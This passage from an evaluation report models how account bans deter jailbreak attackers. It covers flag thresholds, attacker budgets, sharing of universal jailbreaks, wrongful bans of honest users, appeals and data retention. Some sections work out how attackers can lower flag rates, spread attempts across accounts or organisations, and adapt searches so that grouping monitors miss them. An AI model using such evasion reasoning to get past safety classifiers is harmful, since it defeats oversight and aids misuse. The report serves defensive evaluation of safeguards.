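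Linking accounts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success or barely change it, depending on how the service uses the link. If the service adds up the flags from all twenty accounts and closes them together at the fifth, the chance falls back to 2.5%. If it counts flags separately and closes all the linked accounts only when one reaches five, an attacker who spreads the attempts evenly can raise four flags on each account and loses them all at the 81st flag. The chance of success is then 33%, compared with 39% without linkage.

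Linkage can also prevent an attacker from coming back. Let $p$ be the chance of success with one account, and $\lambda$ the chance that a ban identifies the attacker well enough for the service to refuse every later account. The overall chance of success, with unlimited money, is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-\lambda)(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is 2.46%, the attacker eventually succeeds 72% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1%, but only 11% of the time if $\lambda$ is 20%. A service that recognises one returning attacker in five can therefore be better protected than one that makes accounts moderately expensive, at least against attackers with plenty of money.

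### Avoiding flags

Attackers who know about the ban rule will look for attempts that raise fewer flags. These attempts may also be less likely to work, so the evaluator should look at the ratio of $s$ to $f$. Suppose more cautious requests cut $f$ from 0.2 to 0.05 and $s$ from 0.001 to 0.0005. The chance of at least one success with twenty accounts rises from 39% to 63%, although a success takes an average of 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000. If caution cut $s$ to 0.0002, the chance would be 33%, lower than the 39% the attacker would get by ignoring the flags.

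The number of detections can be misleading by itself. An image attack tested by Chen and colleagues triggered only 82 detections per try, fewer than any other attack that succeeded more than a few percent of the time, but it worked in only 14% of tries. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget by the success rate to get the budget needed per successful jailbreak. If the budget is counted in accounts, with one lost per detection, the image attack needs about 590 accounts per success, even though it had the easier goal. The attack with 97 detections, which worked 76% of the time, needs about 130 if its failures used up as many accounts as its successes.

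Evaluators have to measure the flag rate, $f$, on attackers who have adapted to the defence. The grouping monitor of Sabolić and colleagues stopped the unmodified boundary-point search, but it blocked no group of requests from one adapted version, which succeeded on all 35 behaviours. The ordinary classifier could still flag the adapted version's requests individually, so $f$ would not be zero on a real service. But an evaluator who used the flag rate of the unmodified search would greatly overestimate the number of accounts the attacker needs.

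### Sharing a finished jailbreak

The calculation so far assumes that one attacker pays for the whole search. But if the search finds a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without searching again, so the cost can be split among them. With $15 accounts, the search in the example costs $198,330, including $330 for queries. A novice with less than $30,000, as in the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, couldn't pay for it alone. Seven novices could pay for it together if each had nearly $30,000, and a thousand buyers would each pay about $200.

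Buyers also face little risk of a ban. If a copied jailbreak works half the time and each failure raises a flag, a buyer has a 97% chance of success before the fifth flag. Some jailbreaks may not even be sold. A hobbyist who posts one to impress other people has done the whole search, and everyone else can use the result for free.

If the developer fixes the weakness quickly, fewer buyers share the cost of the search. Suppose that ten new people a day would buy the jailbreak. If it works for 30 days, 300 buyers each have to pay about $660 to cover the search. If the developer fixes it after one day, there are only ten buyers, and each has to pay nearly $20,000. Quick fixes are more effective when accounts are expensive. With 26-cent accounts, the whole search costs about $3,760, so ten buyers could cover it for $376 each.

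The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend. The developer can then train its model and classifiers against the jailbreak, though the seller can still sell other copies. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to finish their projects. This delay leaves time for a fix only if the harm takes weeks of work, rather than an afternoon and a few answers.

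An evaluator should report the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak separately from the cost of using a copy. Bans mainly raise the cost of finding one.

### How much each assumption matters

The table starts with the values from the first example and changes one value at a time. The last column gives the result of the stopping rule when a success is worth $10,000 and the cost per attempt is negligible.

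| Assumption | Success with 20 accounts | Average accounts lost before success | Attacker stops if losing an account costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values ($s=0.001$, $f=0.2$, $m=5$) | 39% | 40 | $250 |
| Success ten times rarer ($s=0.0001$) | 4.9% | 400 | $25 |
| Success ten times more common ($s=0.01$) | 99% | 4 | $2,500 |
| Fewer flags ($f=0.05$) | 86% | 10 | $1,000 |
| Every failure raises a flag | 9.5% | 199 | $50 |
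| Ban at the first flag ($m=1$) | 9.5% | 200 | $50 |
| Ban at the twentieth flag ($m=20$) | 86% | 10 | $1,000 |
| Ban delayed by 100 attempts | 92% | 8 | $1,250 |

The second column is for an attacker with a fixed stock of accounts, and the last two are for one who can always buy more. The evaluator compares the last column with an estimate of what losing an account costs the attacker. If the estimate is 26 cents, the attacker continues in every row, so bans alone would not deter this attacker whichever row is closest to the truth. At $3,000, the attacker stops in every row. At $100, the attacker continues in some rows and stops in others, so measuring the inputs more carefully is worth the effort.

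Several rows give nearly the same result because they change $mNs/f$ by the same factor. For instance, banning people at the first flag has almost the same effect on this attacker as flagging every failure. The two policies would affect legitimate users differently, but the table doesn't include those effects.

The success rate is often the least certain input, because tests of strong safeguards produce few successes. If a test finds one success in 1,000 attempts, the best estimate of $s$ is 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00003 to 0.0056. With the other starting values unchanged, an attacker with twenty accounts could have anywhere from a 1% to a 94% chance of success.

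A test that finds no jailbreak also leaves a wide range of possible values for $s$. After 1,000 independent attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on $s$ is about 0.003, or three divided by the number of attempts. Timm and colleagues use the same rule for the models they couldn't jailbreak, and report a minimum cost of $14,200 in each field instead of an infinite one. If $s$ were 0.003, an attacker with twenty accounts would succeed 77% of the time. The tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success below 5% at the same flag rate and ban threshold.

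## Counting legitimate users who are blocked or banned

Closing accounts at the first flag instead of the fifth leaves an attacker with far fewer attempts. The stricter rule will always score better in a test that includes only attackers, because the test has no legitimate users who could be banned by mistake. Almost all users of a real service are legitimate, so a ban rule with a very low error rate can still ban more of them than attackers.

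### Eleven wrongful bans for every correct one

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to attackers. Its ban rule catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags and bans 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore makes 900 correct bans and about 10,000 wrongful ones. If $a$ is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, $d$ the share of attackers caught and $w$ the share of honest users banned, the share of bans that are correct is

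$$\frac{da}{da+w(1-a)}=\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.9\times0.0001+0.001\times0.9999}\approx 8\%.$$

For even half of the bans to be correct, $w$ would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest user in 11,000.

A small test would miss this problem. With 100 attackers and 100 honest users, the same rule would catch about 90 attackers and most likely ban no honest users. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful bans is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 honest accounts with no wrongful bans. Showing that it is below 0.009% would take about 33,000.

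The rate of wrongful bans needs a time period. If a service with 10 million honest users wrongly bans 0.1% of them every month, it will ban nearly 120,000 in a year.

### From wrong flags to wrongful bans

Evaluators often know how many harmless requests a classifier flags, but not how many honest users would lose their accounts as a result. Suppose each honest user sends 100 requests a month, the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, and the errors are independent. The average user then collects 1.2 wrong flags a year. If flags never expire, the ban threshold has these effects:

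| Ban at | Attacker's success with 20 accounts | Honest users banned within a year |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | 9.5% | 70%, or 7 million |
| Fifth flag | 39% | 0.77%, or 77,000 |
| Twentieth flag | 86% | Almost none |

If flags expire at the end of each month, the five-flag rule bans about nine honest users a year instead of 77,000, but expiry also helps an attacker who spreads attempts over several months.

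Some users get more wrong flags than others. The security engineer in the earlier example gets an average of five wrong flags per 1,000 legitimate requests. If the engineer sends 1,000 requests a month, the chance of a ban is 56% each month, even if flags expire monthly. An average over all users would hide this risk almost completely.

Honest users also retry, sometimes because the provider tells them to. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people whose allowed request went unanswered to try again with a narrower scope. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* suggests that developers automatically resend blocked requests to an older model. Each flagged retry moves a user who follows this advice closer to a ban. A service could count several flags on one topic within an hour as a single flag, but this would also help an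 attacker who rewords a harmful request.

### What Anthropic's appeals show

Anthropic publishes the number of appeals and overturned bans alongside its ban totals. The 2026 figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* page, and the 2025 figures come from the January 2026 edition of that page. The last three rows are calculated from these figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
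|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate users whom Anthropic banned. None of these percentages is that rate, and it can't be calculated from the table, which doesn't give the number of legitimate users.

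The figures don't show what share of bans were wrong either, because most banned users never appeal. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic decided every case correctly, 42,000 bans were wrong in the first half of 2026. If wrongly banned users were no more likely to appeal than anyone else, about 10.6% of all bans were wrong, or 1.2 million. The true number is probably between these, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal. It could be higher if reviewers rejected many valid appeals or hadn't reached them yet. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than usual.

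The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as living in an unsupported country. A breakdown by reason for the ban would help separate these explanations.

A random audit would be better evidence than appeals because it would include people who never complained. If reviewers re-examined 400 randomly chosen bans and found 40 mistakes, the company could report that about 10% of its bans were wrong, give or take three percentage points.

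### Responses short of a ban

A service can respond to a suspicious account in several ways, which differ in how much they harm an honest user and how much they reveal to an attacker.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Worry, and perhaps avoiding a legitimate topic | The service is counting flags |
| Slower service | Seconds or minutes per answer | Little, unless a notice explains the delay |
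| Weaker model | A worse answer, sometimes without knowing why | Which requests raise flags, if the switch is noticeable |
| Identity check | Loss of privacy, or of access for people without accepted documents | The account is under suspicion but still open |
| Human review | A stranger reads the conversation | Nothing until the reviewer acts |
| Suspension | Lost work until access returns | Roughly where the threshold is |
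| Ban | Loss of the account and possibly its history | Roughly where the threshold is, at the price of a new account |

The harm to wrongly flagged users depends heavily on the penalty. If the service in the base-rate example delayed one answer by ten seconds for each of the 10,000 honest users it wrongly flagged, they would lose about 28 hours in total. Locking each of them out for 15 hours would raise that total to 150,000 hours.

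A service can therefore accept a much higher error rate when its response is mild. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. On a service with a million sessions a day, that could mean up to 50,000 sessions in which at least one request gets a worse answer, and most of those sessions would belong to honest users if attackers are as rare as in the example. This may be acceptable for protection against biological weapons, but closing 50,000 accounts a day would not be.

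A service can also use a milder response to decide whom to ban. Suppose it asks all 10,900 flagged users for identification and bans only those who fail. If 95% of the honest users and 20% of the attackers pass, it bans 500 honest users and 720 attackers. Most of the bans are now correct, though the service catches only 72% of attackers instead of 90%. Human review could do better. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 10,900 accounts would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

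Gradual responses seem better than immediate bans when most flagged users are innocent, because the service can still block each dangerous answer while it investigates. They do give attackers time to stop or move to another account, but an immediate ban adds little protection unless the next attempt is likely to get past the block.

### Bans on whole organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off every employee of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, from Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that about 60 people lost access, the notice didn't explain which rule they had broken, and the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the ban was apparently a false positive. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO*, the staff also lost their conversation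 histories and connections to other software during the ban.

The reporting doesn't establish what triggered the ban, but organisations are especially at risk if a service adds up all their users' flags. Under a rule that bans at five unexpired flags, an honest user who averages 0.1 wrong flags a month will almost never be banned. Sixty such users average six a month between them, so the same rule would ban their organisation in about 71% of months. Anthropic issues warnings to API customers based on violations across the whole account.

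The service could allow larger customers more flags by setting a limit per 1,000 requests. At five per 1,000, the 60 employees could raise 29 flags on their 6,000 monthly requests without a ban. But a malicious employee could then raise about 23 of those 29 flags, and an attacker working alone could add thousands of harmless requests to lower their flag rate. Counting flags separately for each person avoids both problems inside an organisation, if the customer tells the service which employee sent each request.

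Evaluators should count the people who lose access as well as the accounts or organisations banned. Counting the Belo case as one wrongful ban would leave out about 59 people.

### Safety researchers

Jailbreak researchers send the same kinds of requests as attackers, so a detector that works well will flag both. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the 2024 proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted work lost access repeatedly, without warning. Lost subscriptions can quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars, and bans on their payment cards and email addresses make it harder to return. Many researchers worked on Meta's downloadable Llama models instead, partly because they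 didn't risk losing an account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asks companies for two commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for testing and reporting flaws. Researchers also need a technical safe harbour, because a promise not to sue doesn't stop an automated ban. Under this second commitment, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offers independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeal, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake.

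Genuine researchers are hard to recognise. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts in advance, or giving researchers a fair appeal after a suspension. Advance approval lets a long test run without interruption, but it may exclude people without an institution. Anyone can appeal, but appeals are slow. A tester who triggered 12 bans, as in the earlier example, and waited a week for each appeal would lose 12 weeks.

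An attacker could also pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, including prompt reporting of flaws, so an attacker who kept a jailbreak secret would not qualify. This answer works well for lawsuits and restoring accounts, but it is less convincing for exemptions granted in advance, because the attacker may already have the dangerous answer by the time anyone examines their conduct. For the most dangerous subjects, it makes sense to check researchers' identities before exempting them and to log what they do.

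Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that safe harbours should cover them too, and points out that developers could promise this in contracts without waiting for legislation.

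OpenAI and Anthropic mostly channel jailbreak research through their own programmes. To join either company's bounty for biological jailbreaks, researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants need its permission to publish even jailbreaks it has fixed. That may protect the public from copied attacks, but it lets the company decide which weaknesses outsiders can discuss. OpenAI (2026) runs a separate public bounty that excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans. This could give testers an authorised way to run part of the ban test described earlier.

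Security researchers can also apply for verification. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new configuration options in the programming tool Git and receiving a notice that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's policy. The notice directed him to a verification programme for security work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply for defensive work and should hear back within two days. Only organisations can apply for access to offensive testing, and Anthropic aims to respond to them within two weeks but currently takes longer. Approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An evaluator should therefore measure false positives separately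 for verified and unverified researchers.

### Keeping histories to detect attacks

Comparing requests over time requires storing them, and nearly all of them come from honest users. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days. The rule overrode zero-data-retention agreements, under which a provider deletes a business customer's requests after processing them. Some customers have since received exemptions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason, because hundreds of slight variations of a prompt are easier to recognise together. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in some cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system logs each access.

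A wrong flag can reduce someone's privacy even if it doesn't lead to a penalty. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally erases a consumer's deleted chat within 30 days. If its automated systems flag the chat as a violation, Anthropic can keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

Shorter retention protects users but gives a detector less to compare. Someone who makes ten jailbreak attempts a day leaves 300 requests in a 30-day history, ten in a 24-hour history, and none with zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction alone, so they are stateless. Under such a contract, a provider can't compare the text of past requests, but it can still ban an account after five flags, because a count of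 flags doesn't contain any prompts. An evaluator should therefore test zero-retention access separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to combine detection with privacy by letting automated systems compare requests that the customer stores. With the system OpenAI is testing, the company learns only the type and severity of a suspected violation. Anthropic's version entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that this version sends the customer's security team an alert without the prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

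Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that human reviewers remain useful for clearing false positives, and leaves the reviewing to the customer's own staff. These reviewers know which colleagues do security work, so honest employees should benefit. But if the attackers run the account, they would be reviewing their own alerts. An evaluator should also check whether the system can compare requests from different customers. If it can't, attackers could avoid detection by spreading their attempts across several organisations.

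Appeals become harder when the provider can't read the evidence. A wrongly suspended customer may have to choose between staying locked out and handing over the confidential conversations the system was meant to protect. OpenAI lets customers share relevant material when they appeal. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals among the challenges these systems still face.

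### What to publish beside the attack success rate

A developer that reports a drop in attack success should publish the following figures for the same detector version, thresholds and ban rule:

| Figure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Wrong flags | Per 1,000 legitimate requests, with separate rates for security, biology and safety research |
| Legitimate users penalised | Per million legitimate users per month, for each response from a warning to a ban |
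| Wrongful bans | As a share of all bans, estimated from a random audit |
| Appeals | Number received, decided and upheld, by reason for the ban, with the median time to restore access |
| Organisation-wide bans | Number of people who lost access, as well as the number of organisations |
| Stored histories | How long the service keeps requests, who can read them, and the share of traffic it cannot compare over time |
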